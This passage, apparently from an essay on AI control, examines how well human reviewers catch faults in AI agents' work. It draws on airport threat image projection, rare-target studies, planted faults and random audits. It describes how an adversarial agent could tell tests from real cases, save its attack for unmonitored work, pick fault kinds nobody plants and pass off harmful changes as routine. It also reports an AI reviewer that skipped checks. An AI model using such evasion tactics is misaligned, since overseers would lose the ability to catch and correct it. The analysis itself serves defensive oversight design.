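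If a team can set the error rate of each review, as in some interactive proofs, it can make each retry harder. It might allow a false acceptance rate of 2.5% on the first attempt and 1.25% on the second, then keep halving the rate for each further attempt. The chance that any attempt is falsely accepted then stays below 5%, however often the adversary tries.

An agent can also keep acting while people decide what to do. In an incident that Pistillo and colleagues describe, OpenAI's monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another 2.5 hours. A surge of flags could make such delays much longer. At 50 transcripts a week, reviewers would need almost two years to read 5,000, although a company could presumably speed up in an emergency. A realistic test should therefore include a surge of flags and measure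 how long it takes to stop the agent.

### Planting faults in daily work

Reviewers may be more careful during a special exercise than during routine work. Many airports measure screeners' everyday performance with threat image projection, a form of fault seeding in which software adds a stored X-ray image of a weapon or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, explain that this gives screeners feedback they would otherwise lack, because real threats are so rare. Employers also use the results to decide who needs more training. At the European airport in the study, screeners detected 88% of the projected threats.

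The US auditors' covert tests, in which only 3 of 70 attempts failed, gave a very different result. The two figures come from different countries and kinds of test, so they are not directly comparable. But projection measures only how well a screener reads an image, while a covert test also covers whatever else can go wrong at a checkpoint. The auditors often found that staff had not followed procedure.

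Projected threats also serve to keep threats from becoming too rare. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) describes an artificial baggage task in which cutting the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% quadrupled the miss rate. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a study in which students looked for cancerous blood cells. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51.1% of the cancerous ones. A majority vote of seven students did even worse, because most of them were making the same mistake.

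The problem also affects trained staff. In an experiment reported in Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*, airport screeners found more banned objects when those objects were common, and the improvement persisted when the objects became rare again. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of trials from a smartphone game and found that players were very poor at detecting the rarest items.

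People want more evidence before raising an alarm when they expect few targets. Planting more targets makes them readier to raise it, which catches more real targets but can also produce more false alarms. Chen and Howe compared having two observers screen each simulated mammogram with having a single observer who also saw many planted targets. The second method found more real targets and raised more false alarms, but it did not convincingly improve people's ability to tell images with targets from images without them. Some earlier studies of cell samples and baggage did find such an improvement.

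Planted cases can also help to correct reviewers' answers afterwards. Epping and colleagues ran a field experiment on a website where people label medical images for prizes. Some participants gave the probability that a cell was cancerous instead of answering yes or no. The researchers then adjusted each probability p using this formula:

log(p′ / (1 − p′)) = α · log(p / (1 − p)) + β

They estimated α and β from images with known answers. If α is 1 and β is log 3, for example, a reported probability of 30% becomes 56%. They adjusted each person's answers, averaged them across nine people, and then adjusted the average. When 20% of the images showed cancerous cells, groups who answered yes or no missed 28% of those images, while the adjusted averages missed about 9% and had a false alarm rate of about 3%.

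### Whether this works for AI review

It is unclear how well these results transfer to reviewing AI work. A screener looks for known kinds of object in a picture, while a code reviewer reads for several minutes, looking for a fault that could take almost any form. Planted faults may also help people notice only similar faults. In one experiment that Chen and Howe describe, people found a rare tool more often when another tool appeared frequently. But a water bottle in 44% of the images did not help them find a gun that appeared in 1%. Planting calculation errors in the shop's code may therefore do little to help reviewers notice that an agent has read the password file.

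Some evidence suggests a similar effect in AI review. Anthropic's testers became less likely to refuse a dangerous command after many harmless ones, although fatigue could also explain this. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewed financial drafts after being told how common errors were. When the rate was 2%, it checked nothing about three-quarters of the time. It caught every planted error when it made enough checks, so it missed errors because it didn't check for them. This experiment is not direct evidence about people.

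Measuring reviewers' performance probably transfers better than changing their habits, because a low catch rate is a warning whatever causes it. A high rate is harder to interpret, and Litvak notes that nobody knows how closely the planted errors in that study resemble those in real papers.

Reviewers may also learn to recognise the tests. Screeners in the study by Riz à Porta and colleagues judged that 34% of the projected images had visible flaws or showed an unrealistic scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. A screener who learns to spot these signs could have a high hit rate on the tests and still miss a real gun. Pistillo and colleagues expect tests with planted flaws to overstate real detection rates, since both people and AI models behave differently when they suspect they are being tested.

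If an adversarial agent can tell tests from real cases, it can behave well in the tests and save its attack for a real case. It can also choose a kind of fault that nobody plants. The shop can make this harder by basing planted faults on real past mistakes, having several people write them, and using each only once. It should keep the list of planted faults where the agent cannot read it. Afterwards, it can ask reviewers which cases they thought were tests. If they guess better than chance, the measured catch rate is probably too high. The shop also has to remove every planted fault before the code reaches customers.

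### Light review or random audits

Planted faults measure what reviewers catch, but not how many real faults remain in work they approved. Random audits can help estimate that number. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) suggests that companies track defects in randomly selected AI outputs, along with how people reviewed each output and when someone discovered the defect.

Audits take time away from ordinary review. Suppose the shop receives 1,000 changes a month and has 100 hours to review them. It can spend six minutes on every change or two hours on each of 50 changes chosen at random. Assume the short review catches 40% of ordinary mistakes but only 1% of faults designed to pass it, and the long review catches 90% of both. The long reviews cover 5% of changes, so their chance of catching any particular fault is 0.05 × 0.90 = 4.5%.

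| Chance of catching a fault | Six minutes on every change | Two hours on 50 changes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mistake | 40% | 4.5% |
| Fault designed to pass the short review | 1% | 4.5% |

Light review is far better at catching ordinary mistakes, but random audits are better against an adversary who has studied the light review. The difference grows if the adversary keeps submitting bad changes. Over 50 of them, the audits have a 90% chance of catching at least one, compared with 39% for light review. The adversary must not be able to predict which changes the shop will audit, so the shop should choose them after submission.

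However, a single bad change still escapes the audits 95.5% of the time. If the adversary gains one unit from each bad change that gets through, the penalty for being caught must exceed about 21 units to make the attempt unprofitable. Penalties also do not help with irreversible harm, so the shop should fully review every change that could cause it and divide the remaining time between light review and random audits. Someone other than the agent has to decide which changes could cause such harm, because an adversary would describe its change as routine.
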